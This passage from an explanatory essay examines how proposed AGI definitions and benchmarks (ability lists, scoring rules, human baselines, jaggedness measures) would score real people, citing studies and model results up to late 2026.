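| Height | 1,055 |
| Chest circumference | 302 |
| Sleeve length | 143 |
| Crotch height | 73 |
| Torso circumference | 28 |
| Hip circumference | 12 |
| Neck circumference | 6 |
| Waist circumference | 3 |
| Thigh circumference | 2 |
| Crotch length | 0 |

Daniels checked 100 more measurements of one of the two men who had been average on all nine dimensions. Only 62 of those measurements were in the middle 40% of the population, so being average on the first nine did not make him average on the rest.

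Daniels's counts imply that about 1 man in 350,000 would have passed if the ten dimensions had been unrelated. The real figure is higher. *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design* (Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues, 2022) repeated the test with newer data and a slightly wider band. It found three average people among 6,068 US military personnel, or about 1 in 2,000, and none among 2,391 civilians. If the military rate held worldwide, there would be about 3.9 million average people (the paper prints 387.1 million because of a misplaced decimal point).

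All three were men, and no women in the military sample remained after the sixth measurement. Pettys-Baker and colleagues say that combining men's and women's measurements may introduce bias. The average of two groups may describe neither well, which is also a risk for an AGI test whose threshold is based on a mixed sample of people.

The airmen are an imperfect analogy for AGI thresholds. A man could fall outside Daniels's band by being too tall or too short, but an AGI threshold is a floor, so no one fails it by scoring too high. This is why about 1 person in 11 would meet a median floor, while none of the airmen fit the band. Daniels's result supports the general point about combining many requirements, but it is not an estimate of how many people would pass an AGI test.

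### When the human baseline is a panel

A benchmark's human score can describe what a typical person achieves or what at least one member of a group achieves, and these can be very different. This is true of ARC-AGI, for example, a series of tests of reasoning about unfamiliar problems. In the original version, a test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

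In 2024 Solim LeGris and colleagues gave the 800 public puzzles from that version to 1,729 people, each of whom tried a handful. For 790 of the puzzles, at least one person found the solution within three attempts. But on average, people solved only 76% of the puzzles they tried from the easier set and 64% from the harder one. So although humans as a group can solve nearly all of these puzzles, the typical person cannot.

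ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, included a puzzle in the second version only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. A human panel therefore scores 100% by construction, while the average test-taker scored about 60%. If a contract required a machine to match "human performance" on this test, the threshold could be either number.

ARC-AGI-3, the interactive version, allows a comparison with a more ordinary person. AGI Society reports that ARC Prize compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number its median human takes. Even this standard becomes hard to meet if a drafter requires beating the median on every level, since people who take fewer actions than the median on one level may take more on the next.

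Real people can fail the Turing test, although it has no panel score. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a version in 2025 in which a judge chatted by text for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time, then decided which was the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a humanlike character, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time and picked the real person only 27% of the time.

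GPT-4.5 would have met a threshold of "judged human at least half the time", but its human opponents as a group would not. Their scores depended on the machine they faced, since in this format every win for the machine is a loss for a person. The same people would have done much better against a less convincing chatbot. The result is evidence of how well GPT-4.5 could imitate a person in a short chat, and a poor basis for deciding who has general intelligence.

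### People the tests shut out

The pass rates above assume that everyone can take every test. Official figures show how many people cannot, or would start at a serious disadvantage.

| Group | Estimated size |
|---|---|
| Adults without upper secondary education | About 9% of Americans aged 25 and over (Census Bureau, 2022); roughly a fifth of 25-to-64-year-olds on average in OECD countries |
| People with disabling hearing loss | About 430 million, or over 5% of the world's population (World Health Organization) |
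| Blind people | About 43 million in 2020, or roughly 0.5% of the world's population (Vision Loss Expert Group) |
| Adults with low literacy | 26% on average in the OECD's 2023 survey of adult skills |

These groups overlap, so the percentages cannot be added, and belonging to a group does not always mean failing a test. Most people with disabling hearing loss can hear something, and many would pass some auditory tests with a hearing aid if the rules allowed one. In the OECD survey, low literacy means Level 1 or below, where adults can at best find information in short, simple texts. Many of these adults can read but would struggle to find the typos in a long document, as the test by Hendrycks and colleagues requires.

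Schooling affects how people score, and the schooling requirement for the sample proposed by Burnell and colleagues would also raise the score they need. Suppose the requirement removed a fifth of adults, and that those adults were the lowest scorers in every faculty. The median of the remaining group would then be at the 60th percentile of the whole population. With correlations of 0.5 between faculties, the share of all adults who reached the median in all ten would fall from 1 in 11 to about 1 in 20. The real effect would be smaller, because many people who left school early would outscore graduates on attention, social cognition or memory.

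For most people, the all-domains rule is a much bigger obstacle than hearing, sight or schooling. If the bar in each domain is the median score, the rule excludes about nine in ten of the people who can take every test. But a hearing person who fails by a few points might pass on another day, while a person born deaf will fail a compulsory listening test every time.

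## Whether excluding people makes a definition wrong

Some people think an AGI definition that excludes so many humans is simply wrong. Others want a threshold that most people don't meet, and still others deny that people have general intelligence.

### Definitions that leave out their own examples

In 2025 a writer on an online forum argued that the average person, and arguably most people, should count as generally intelligent under any sensible definition. The writer mainly objected to requiring that AGI do anything a human can do, which in effect means matching Einstein. The public then hears that AI is far from "human-level", when the level meant is one that almost nobody reaches.

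The author proposed more modest terms:

- Baby AGI can solve unfamiliar problems at a level well inside the human range, even if below average.
- Weak AGI reasons as well as people do, but may lack long-term memory, perception or the ability to keep learning.
- Strong AGI can do everything the average person can do on a computer.

The author thought that baby AGI had arrived with GPT-4 or with the first models trained to reason at length, and that weak AGI was close. The author would use "superintelligence" for a machine that matched the best humans at everything.

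The definition of strong AGI may fail the author's own test. If "the average person" means someone at the median in every ability, only about 1 person in 11 meets the definition, assuming ten abilities with typical correlations. About half of all people qualify as weak AGI, because they reason at least as well as the median person, and nearly everyone qualifies as baby AGI.

Chen and colleagues avoid excluding people in their *Nature* comment. They start from a common definition of AGI, a system that can do almost every cognitive task a human can, which also leaves unclear which human is meant. But they require only "sufficient" breadth and depth. They use clear examples of general intelligence, such as people, to show how much is sufficient, so people qualify by definition.

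Chen and colleagues then compare the evidence for general intelligence in people and in language models. Johnson describes their three tiers of evidence: ordinary literacy and conversation; expert feats, such as olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields; and revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues judged that leading language models had already reached the second tier. We credit people with general intelligence after ordinary conversation, which is weaker evidence than these models supply.

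Their approach sets no exact threshold for "sufficient", and they accept that any exact line would be arbitrary. This is tolerable in a philosophical argument, but it would be a serious defect in a contract, where the parties would have to argue about how much breadth is enough.

### The same behaviour from a machine

Many of the comment's critics deny that the same behaviour is equally good evidence of intelligence in a machine and in a person. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, imagines a look-up table that stores a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. It would pass any typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. When a person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answers. Maudlin compares this to judging fruit in a grocery store, where a glance is normally enough, but not if you know that many people have been making convincing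 fakes.

In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating humans and language models as two comparable black boxes. He argues that we have no rival explanation for human cognitive behaviour, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. To establish AGI, he would want evidence that this mechanism cannot fully account for what the system does.

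No machine could meet this requirement, because everything a machine does has some mechanical explanation. If neuroscientists one day explained human behaviour in full, people would fail it too. Vannacci's confidence about the mechanism is also open to dispute, because someone can know that a model predicts text without knowing how it solves a geometry problem. Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful" in building these systems.

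The philosopher Edward Feser goes further in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence* (2026), comparing AI to stage magic. However good the illusion, we know it isn't real magic because we know what kind of method the performer uses. He argues that computers respond to the physical form of symbols, not their meaning, so better programming produces only a better simulation of intelligence. He also considers the definition used by Chen and colleagues circular, since "cognitive" tasks may simply be those that require intelligence. He thinks it is too broad as well, like defining gold as a yellowish metal and then concluding that pyrite is gold.

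Salvaggio (2026), in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, traces the disagreement to functionalism, the theory that whether a system has a mind depends on what it does, not what it is made of. Chen and colleagues are functionalists about intelligence, and Feser is not.

These critics do not have to exclude any human. If general intelligence depends on the process behind the behaviour, a deaf person or a five-year-old can have it while a machine that outperforms both does not. This answers the argument from people completely, but it gives an examiner nothing to measure. The distinction may also be irrelevant to policy. As one of Feser's readers replied, a machine that could do any human job would have enormous consequences whether it was "really" intelligent or only simulating it.

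### What failing a test shows

Excluding some people doesn't by itself make a definition of general intelligence wrong. Passing a test could be sufficient proof of general intelligence without being necessary, just as winning an Olympic marathon proves that someone can run, though most good runners will never win one.

| How the test is used | If a candidate passes | If a candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
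| As sufficient only | It has general intelligence | Nothing follows |
| As necessary only | Nothing follows | It lacks general intelligence |
| As a definition (both) | It has general intelligence | It lacks general intelligence |

The deaf professor is a counterexample only to the uses in the last two rows. Despite her score on the ten-domain test of Hendrycks and colleagues, people can still treat full marks as excellent evidence of AGI. The expert tier in the *Nature* comment can also serve as evidence, though hardly any individual reaches it in several fields. Chen and colleagues count reaching that tier in someone's favour without penalising those who don't.

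This defence doesn't work for anyone who treats passing the test as necessary for AGI. Presenting the test as a definition makes passing both necessary and sufficient, as does a contract in which "AGI means" a system that passes. Concluding from a low score that a system isn't AGI also treats passing as necessary. It is inconsistent to excuse the professor because failing proves nothing and then cite a chatbot's failure as proof that it isn't AGI. A test that is only sufficient can trigger a duty when a system passes, but it can't show that a system that fails is safe to leave alone, so the drafter needs another rule for those systems.

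The defence also does not show that passing is sufficient. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that it is not, because developers can train models on a benchmark or on close imitations of it, and a high score may then disappear when conditions change slightly. Some of their evidence is already out of date, such as their description of AI's mathematical successes as isolated and sometimes obscure, but the logical point still holds. However, they add that general intelligence "would presumably entail strong benchmark performance". This makes strong performance a requirement, which again excludes some people, since many would do badly on a test of graduate-level science.

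Passing a test can also be enough to show general intelligence in a person but not in a machine. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel 2026) gives IQ tests as an example. A person's score may indicate their other abilities because abilities tend to be correlated in humans. Language models can beat the human average on these tests without having the abilities that usually accompany a high score. Chilson and Schwitzgebel are equally cautious about drawing conclusions from failures. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but people fall for optical illusions, and nobody takes that as proof that they lack general intelligence.

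Feser defines intelligence as the capacity to form abstract concepts, combine them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. In his view, skill in mathematics or language comes from this capacity, but immaturity or brain damage can leave an intelligent person without such skill. The same reader objected that an injury can also stop someone from reasoning, so it is unclear why a definition based on the deeper capacity would be less likely to exclude people.

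It is also hard to tell a blocked ability from a missing one. We can in the professor's case because we know about her ears and can see the rest of her work. David Duffy, another commenter at Daily Nous, makes the same allowance for machines. He compares language models to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and says such deficits don't mean a person lacks general intelligence. Anyone who accepts this for patients but not for machines needs a reason, which probably has to come from how the machine works.

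### The case for a bar most people miss

Commenters on the forum post reversed its slogan, saying that a definition of AGI is bad if it *includes* most humans. One argued that nearly everything that makes humanity powerful comes from things most humans can't do. On this view, a machine with below-average problem-solving ability threatens no one, and people who have read for years that AGI might kill everyone will assume the word refers to something capable of doing so.

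The post's author answered that those warnings were mostly about superintelligence, and that muddled terms aren't worth keeping just because people are used to them. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) reproduces a set of separate terms from the philosopher David Chalmers, who used "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for those more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for those as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. Because AI+ is explicitly defined as above human level, the complaint that it excludes people is fair only when someone sets the bar at AI+ and calls it human-level.

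Philosophers replying to Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) offered another reason for a high bar. One thought it reasonable to set the bar at peak human intelligence. Another said that an AI system has far more data, memory and energy than any person, and that a person with the same resources would presumably do at least as well. This commenter suggested comparing machines with humans who have the same demands on energy and space, and likened doing otherwise to firing a projectile from a huge cannon, comparing its path with a bird's, and announcing that we have achieved flight.

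A similar objection is that models need far more examples than children do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took one year. This seems right about chess but less so about intelligence, since learning quickly from little evidence is a large part of what people mean by the word.

Some of the forum's commenters therefore wanted to define AGI by the ability to work out how to do unfamiliar things rather than by a list of existing skills. One proposed the level a median human would reach with a month's training in each task. Most people don't know the rules of chess, for example, but could learn to play passably in that time. This removes much of the unfairness of lists that include calculus or American exam subjects, because never having studied something no longer counts against anyone.

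A definition that requires learning would exclude some people. A patient who can no longer form lasting memories would fail most tests of learning, though she might reason well within a single conversation. Requiring median performance in every task would also exclude many people, with or without training. An examiner would also have to decide how fast a person must be to pass. The post's author agreed that solving new problems was central, but complained that people who stress it often demand it at the level of a genius.

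### Whether humans are general at all

A more radical response is that no definition of general intelligence should have to fit people. Yampolskiy (2020) argues in *Human ≠ AGI* that humans are not general intelligences, so researchers have been wrong to treat "AGI" and "human-level AI" as the same thing. If he is right, a definition of AGI can exclude all of us and still be correct.

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that evolution made humans specialists in surviving in the physical world. They think we feel general only because we can't perceive our blind spots. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but a cheap program beats him, so they say he is good only compared with other humans, who are bad at chess.

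They also appeal to the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method beats all others on average across every possible problem. A system that spreads limited resources across all tasks should do worse than one that concentrates on a few.

Goldfeder and colleagues report that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that the argument confuses general intelligence with *universal* intelligence, which would succeed in every computable environment. In Hassabis and Musk's view, the brain is general because it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real limits people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

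Both sides can be right, because they mean different things by "general". In the ordinary sense, something can be general without covering everything. A general practitioner, for example, doesn't treat every disease. A typical adult, who can cook, argue, read a map and comfort a friend, is very general in this sense, and the argument from people relies only on that. If "general" means able to do everything, the argument fails, but then no finite machine will ever be general either.

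Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher who also commented at Daily Nous, considers the premise about humans the crucial step in the *Nature* comment. Chen and colleagues say one can coherently deny the premise, but they set that view aside as too disconnected from most discussion of AI. Chilson and Schwitzgebel suggest a middle position in which general intelligence comes in degrees that vary across countless goals and environments, with no neutral way to weight them. On this view, people have a lot of general intelligence and apes have some. Someone has to choose where to set any pass mark, and that choice determines which people fall below it.

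Goldfeder and colleagues would replace AGI with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", which can learn to exceed humans at anything important that we do and can also do useful things that we can't. This standard openly excludes every human. But they don't specify what counts as important, or to whom.

### Whose abilities count

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that nobody can define intelligence without making value judgements. They call intelligence a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Calling someone intelligent describes what they can do and also rates those abilities as worth having. *The Relativity of AGI* identifies three things that the phrase "human-level" leaves open to such judgements: the mix of tasks, the way to combine scores, and the resources a candidate may use.

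Human intelligence testing has a long record of filling such gaps badly. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite research on how teachers' expectations and the fear of confirming a stereotype affect different groups' scores. They also cite disability advocates who object that standardised tests ignore how disabled people perform in their actual social surroundings. They recall a 1923 complaint that intelligence had come to mean whatever the tests measured.

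Tang, Lin and colleagues (2026) apply this criticism to AGI in *Cripping AI*, a work of disability scholarship. They argue that "human baselines" favour a limited set of abilities, such as mathematics and fluent English, and neglect others, such as communicating by gaze and gesture. They also object to judging sign-language systems against hearing interpreters instead of the way deaf people sign. Whoever writes an ability list decides who counts as lacking an ability. If the list gives marks for transcribing speech but none for following sign language, a deaf signer loses points while a hearing person who can't sign loses none.

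Chilson and Schwitzgebel find a similar problem with calling today's lopsided systems "savants", a word many autistic people dislike because of the stereotype behind it. They prefer "strange intelligence", meaning strange to us, and want people to say openly who "us" is.

One might reply that every measurement involves choices, and that this doesn't make any particular choice wrong. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would agree. They think people can legitimately disagree about the value judgements in AGI definitions, but object when these are presented as purely technical or when a few companies settle them alone. A listening test is easy to justify for a system that will answer emergency calls, but much harder to justify as part of the definition of "general intelligence".

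Adding neglected abilities to a definition to make it more inclusive can exclude more people. If a definition required a pass in each of ten domains, adding sign language as an eleventh would exclude nearly all hearing people, as well as the deaf people who already failed. To include both groups, the definition has to accept either ability, for example by testing whether a candidate can follow a conversation in speech, sign or text.

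## How uneven AI systems score against human ability lists

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models on their ten-domain test. GPT-4 (2023) got 27% and GPT-5 (2025) got 57%. Both models are now out of date, but the test's official website still listed no others in August 2026, so their scores remain the best worked example of an uneven profile.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
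|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4 but gained none in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. In retrieval, both models got four of the six points for producing ideas quickly and none of the four for avoiding invented facts. GPT-5 could describe and generate pictures but scored no points for rotating shapes mentally or finding a path through a maze.

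### One profile, several verdicts

If a law set the threshold at 50%, GPT-5 would pass on the average of its ten domain scores. It would fail if the law required half marks in every domain, because it reaches half marks in only five. It would also fail on the geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, because its zero for memory storage makes the product zero.

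These scoring rules all give the same result at the 100% pass mark that Hendrycks and colleagues chose, and Aguilera Briones accordingly finds that the tested systems clearly miss the standard of a well-educated adult. The choice of rule starts to matter once someone lowers the pass mark, as a legislator might to make a trigger take effect earlier.

### A score that rewards balance

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to averaging because it lets a very high score in one domain hide a complete failure in another. He argues that abilities depend on each other, as reasoning does on working memory, so the weakest one can limit the whole system. His alternative uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with an adjustable exponent p:

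AGIₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the domain scores. Lowering p gives more influence to the low scores. For a system with 100 in reasoning and 20 in memory, the results are:

| p | Name | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary average | 60 |
| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric mean | 45 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 33 |
| Towards −∞ | Lowest score | 20 |

Any single value of p would be arbitrary, so Fourati averages the results over the range from −1 to 1:

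Coherence score = ½ ∫ AGIₚ dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

GPT-4 has a coherence score of 7% and GPT-5 has 24%. A perfectly balanced system would get the same result at every p, so its coherence score would equal its average. (Fourati uses a total of 58% for GPT-5, one point above the published 57%.)

A score of zero is a problem when p is negative, because the formula then divides by the score. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, so his table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16% instead of 0. That 16% depends on the number chosen, and with ten domains, a number a thousand times smaller would halve it. The coherence score is less sensitive to this choice and would still be about 22% with true zeros.

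The coherence score is very sensitive to the first few points gained in a domain where a system had scored zero. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise unchanged. Its average would rise by only three points, but its coherence score would more than double, to about 54%. The formula doesn't establish that a little memory is that valuable, though it may be.

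As evidence for his measure, Fourati notes that GPT-5's 24% is closer to its scores on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, than its average is. Those scores were 10% and 18%. GPT-4's 7% is also close to its 6% on a hard reasoning benchmark. This is weak support, since a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage on a ten-domain profile aren't in the same units.

Scores under a strict rule also depend on how finely the test divides abilities. When Fourati applies the geometric mean inside each domain, GPT-5's auditory score drops from 60% to nearly zero because it scored zero on rhythm. Its reasoning score drops from 70% to 19% or 5%, depending on the weights. Under the same method, a graduate who moves a mouse pointer more slowly than average would miss one of the ten speed tasks, which would reduce her speed score, and then her overall score, to zero.

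### People under the same rules

A deaf adult who signs and doesn't speak would score 88% on the same test if she lost only the ten auditory points and the two for auditory working memory. A deaf person who speaks fluently might keep three points for voice and reach 91%. A patient who can no longer form long-term memories would score at most 90%, and probably less, because the working memory domain includes answering questions about a whole film.

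| Rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Deaf signer | Patient with amnesia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 27% | 57% | 88% | 90% |
| Domains with at least half marks | 2 | 5 | 9 | 9 |
| Coherence score | 7% | 24% | 37% | 38% |
| Geometric mean, with true zeros | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The geometric mean and the lowest score show GPT-5's missing memory most clearly, and they put both women level with GPT-4. The coherence score ranks the people above the AI systems, but still gives them well under 50%. Fourati writes that a system that fails completely in long-term memory or perception cannot be "general", whatever its average. By that standard, the patient would have stopped being generally intelligent when she had her brain injury.

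A rule requiring half marks in nine of the ten domains would pass both women and fail GPT-5. It would also pass a machine with full marks in everything except memory storage, because that machine would have the same ten scores as the patient. No formula that uses only those scores can pass her and fail the machine. To separate them, an examiner would need other information, such as how they think or how they cope outside the test.

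It may be reasonable for an employer to reject both for a job that requires remembering clients from week to week. The employer can do this without taking any view on general intelligence.

### Whether workarounds count

People with amnesia often keep diaries, and AI developers use similar methods. A language model can only work with what fits in its context window, the stretch of text it can take in at once, so engineers load earlier conversations or an entire codebase into it. They also connect the model to a search tool to reduce invented facts.

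Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create a "brittle illusion of general capability". They argue that long contexts take a lot of computing power and fail when work builds up over days or weeks. A search tool can look up facts but doesn't give the system a record of its own experience. They suggest that a real memory might be a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) in response to new experiences.

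An online critic of the definition replied that the paper gives no principle for telling a workaround from a real ability. GPT-5 took the test in a mode that sometimes writes out its reasoning before answering. This arguably uses writing skill to make up for weak logic, yet the paper doesn't count it as a workaround. The critic added that expense can't be the principle either, since the usual way of training these models is itself an expensive workaround. A system made of several simple parts might also think as well as a person and still fail, because the test assumes a single self-contained mind.

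The critic is right that the line looks arbitrary, but an examiner could settle part of the disagreement by setting a task that lasts for weeks. If long contexts fail on work of that length, the results will show it, so there would be no need to ban the workaround in advance.

Burnell and colleagues' framework concerns what a system can do, not how it does it. They would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. Developers often don't disclose how their systems work, the parts may be hard to separate, and results for the bare model wouldn't show how the product performs. They admit drawbacks to this approach. The intelligence credited to a model would depend on the software around it, as if a person were judged more intelligent for using a calculator. A history quiz would no longer test memory if the system could search the internet. At a minimum, they would require that people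 in the comparison group get the same tools.

Allowing tools in the test affects strict rules far more than lenient ones. GPT-5 lost ten points for memory storage and four for invented facts. If tools earned back all fourteen points, its average would rise from 57% to 71%, while its geometric mean, a stricter measure, would rise from 0 to about 65%. If a drafter chooses a strict rule but doesn't specify which tools are permitted, whoever runs the test will make the most important decision.

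OpenAI has since built a workaround of this kind into Codex, its coding agent. GPT-6 Astra can keep notes there when its context window fills up, and can search earlier windows for details the notes left out. Previous models relied on repeated summaries, which could lose the reason a fix had failed. Presumably, Burnell and colleagues would count this as part of the system's memory, and Hendrycks and colleagues would call it another contortion.

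### Test results from late 2026

The two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 show how much this choice can matter. In the standard set-up, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other set-up also preserves its hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at several levels of reasoning effort:

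| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

At low effort, the same model either fails most of the test or nearly completes it, depending on the set-up. ARC Prize publishes both results because the standard set-up compares models from different companies on equal terms, while the other shows what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed in the standard set-up. But preserving the model's reasoning seems fairer when comparing it with people, since human players remember what they were thinking from one move to the next.

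When its reasoning was preserved, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The baseline is the median among people who completed a level, so it is a higher standard than the typical participant's performance. Astra would still fail a rule that required beating the baseline on every level. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of life.

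AGI Society compared Astra with a much wider range of proposed tests in September 2026. It found no generally accepted test for AGI, and Astra had no direct results on some of the proposed ones. For the Turing test, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. The scores OpenAI reported for Astra varied widely: 97.6% on the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test for software agents.

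Entering these percentages into an ability list requires human scores on the same tasks. Hardly anyone could solve the FrontierMath problems, so 97.6% there is far above human level, but 41.4% on another test could be above or below it.

AGI Society also warns against pooling the achievements of several machines. Astra only helped to formalise and check the proof that OpenAI announced for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model produced the proof. Crediting Astra with it would be the same mistake as expecting one person to have everyone's skills, except that it would favour the machine.

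Burnell and colleagues published their framework in March 2026 without scoring any real system. Good tests were missing for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, among other areas. When Google announced the framework, it also launched a public contest to design tests for five of the ten faculties.

### Whether AI is becoming less uneven

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure unevenness. For each task, they calculate how many standard deviations a model scores above or below the human average, and they cap the result at three in either direction. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of those results:

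J = √((1/N) · Σ (zᵢ − z̄)²)

N is the number of tasks, zᵢ is the capped result on task i, and z̄ is the average capped result. An index of zero means the model is equally far above or below people on every task. A model counts as jagged only if its pattern of strengths and weaknesses differs from the human one.

Their worked example has just two tasks, a mathematics competition and the original ARC-AGI puzzles:

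| Model | Mathematics | Puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The index fell because Gemini improved more at puzzles, its weaker task. Morris and colleagues present this as an illustration of the method, not a finding about AI. Their human reference scores for mathematics come from strong students who sat a competition, while those for puzzles come from a broader group. If they had compared the models' mathematics scores with those of average adults, both models would probably have reached the cap of three. The indices would then have been about 2.0 and 1.3, higher but still falling.

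Because of the cap, once a model is three standard deviations above people at a task, further improvement there no longer affects the index. A model could therefore become far more capable at something dangerous while its index fell, as long as its weaker abilities were catching up.

AI models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed 96 model configurations (a model at different effort settings counts more than once) on twelve benchmarks from July 2026. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79, and a single component explained 79% of the variation in scores. In people, a single component usually explains 40 to 60%, according to Krakauer (2026) in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, so AI models appear to have a stronger common factor.

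Some of the leading factor reflects progress over time, since newer models tend to do better at everything. Zhu found that release date accounted for about half of the factor's variation. Several factors together also predicted a model's score on a held-out benchmark better than a single factor did, at least with the statistical methods that fitted best. The analysis left out the only benchmark that involved images because too few models had a score on it.

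Krakauer looked for change over time in four older benchmarks. The common component explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. This could mean models have started to specialise, but the later group contained only four models, and Krakauer treats the result as provisional.

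AI models' scores can show a strong common factor even when each model's abilities are very uneven. Suppose three models score 10, 20 and 30 in memory and 80, 90 and 100 in mathematics. The two sets of scores are perfectly correlated, yet every model scores 70 points lower in memory than in mathematics. If every model scored zero in memory, those scores would not vary, so the factor analysis would have to leave out the models' most serious weakness.

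Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, analyzed 156 models and found a single general factor across ten benchmarks. They then gave ten models adapted versions of three tests that psychologists use with patients. The best models matched or beat a small group of people on the text versions, but did worse when the same kind of task came as pictures. On one of the tests, Raven's matrices, people did better with pictures, scoring 81% compared with about 44% on text.

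In another of the tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and tries not to search the same place twice. People made most of their mistakes because they forgot earlier moves, and they were nearly perfect when they could see a record of those moves. The models had that record throughout, but several still scored close to zero on the hardest picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 63% to 99% when the researchers added a text description that contained no information beyond what was in the picture. Only eleven people took part, so the human averages are rough, but the models' failures are too large to be explained by the small sample.

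An analysis posted online in late summer 2026, before Astra's release, put models and people on the same four scales. The best models scored above even committees of experts in scientific knowledge. In abstract puzzles, they were probably above the average person and still below experts. Only 6% of the possible scores were available, and some runs of the analysis placed people differently. The single-scale version had to leave out eight benchmarks that are easy for people and hard for AI, the ones most likely to reveal unevenness.

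Progress may also be widening some gaps between AI systems' stronger and weaker abilities. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability began to rise faster in 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, but it cautions that the speed-up may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check. Developers can train a model on millions of mathematics and programming problems because a computer can mark the answers, but tact and good judgement are harder to mark this way.

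Astra's ARC-AGI-3 result shows that a well-known weakness can disappear within months. It is unclear whether profiles as a whole are becoming more even, because nobody has published a full ability-list profile for a late-2026 model.

### What it means to misclassify a system

GPT-5 could not remember a conversation from the day before, so it was fair to say that it was not human-level. It could still have needed safeguards, because none of the ten domains measures hacking or knowledge of dangerous viruses. Hendrycks and colleagues define "cyberwarfare AI" and "pandemic AI" separately from AGI, and note that such systems could arrive before it.

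A rule can therefore wrongly exempt a system that has been correctly classified under the rule's definition. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested without its production safeguards, scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. A law that applied only to systems with full marks in all ten domains would still exempt Astra if it scored zero for memory storage.

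Stricter scoring rules make this kind of exemption more likely, because the more a rule rewards balanced abilities, the longer a dangerous system with uneven abilities can stay below the threshold. An imaginary system that scores exactly 60% in every domain would know less than GPT-5, be worse at mathematics and read less well, so it would probably be less useful to a hacker. Yet it would score three points higher than GPT-5 on the average, 36 points higher on the coherence score and 60 points higher on the geometric mean.

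## AGI definitions in contracts and bills

Very few documents have made money or legal duties depend on AGI. The best known is OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, which contained an AGI clause from 2019 until April 2026. American lawmakers have also defined AGI and superintelligence in bills, one of which would impose prison sentences.

### The OpenAI–Microsoft clause

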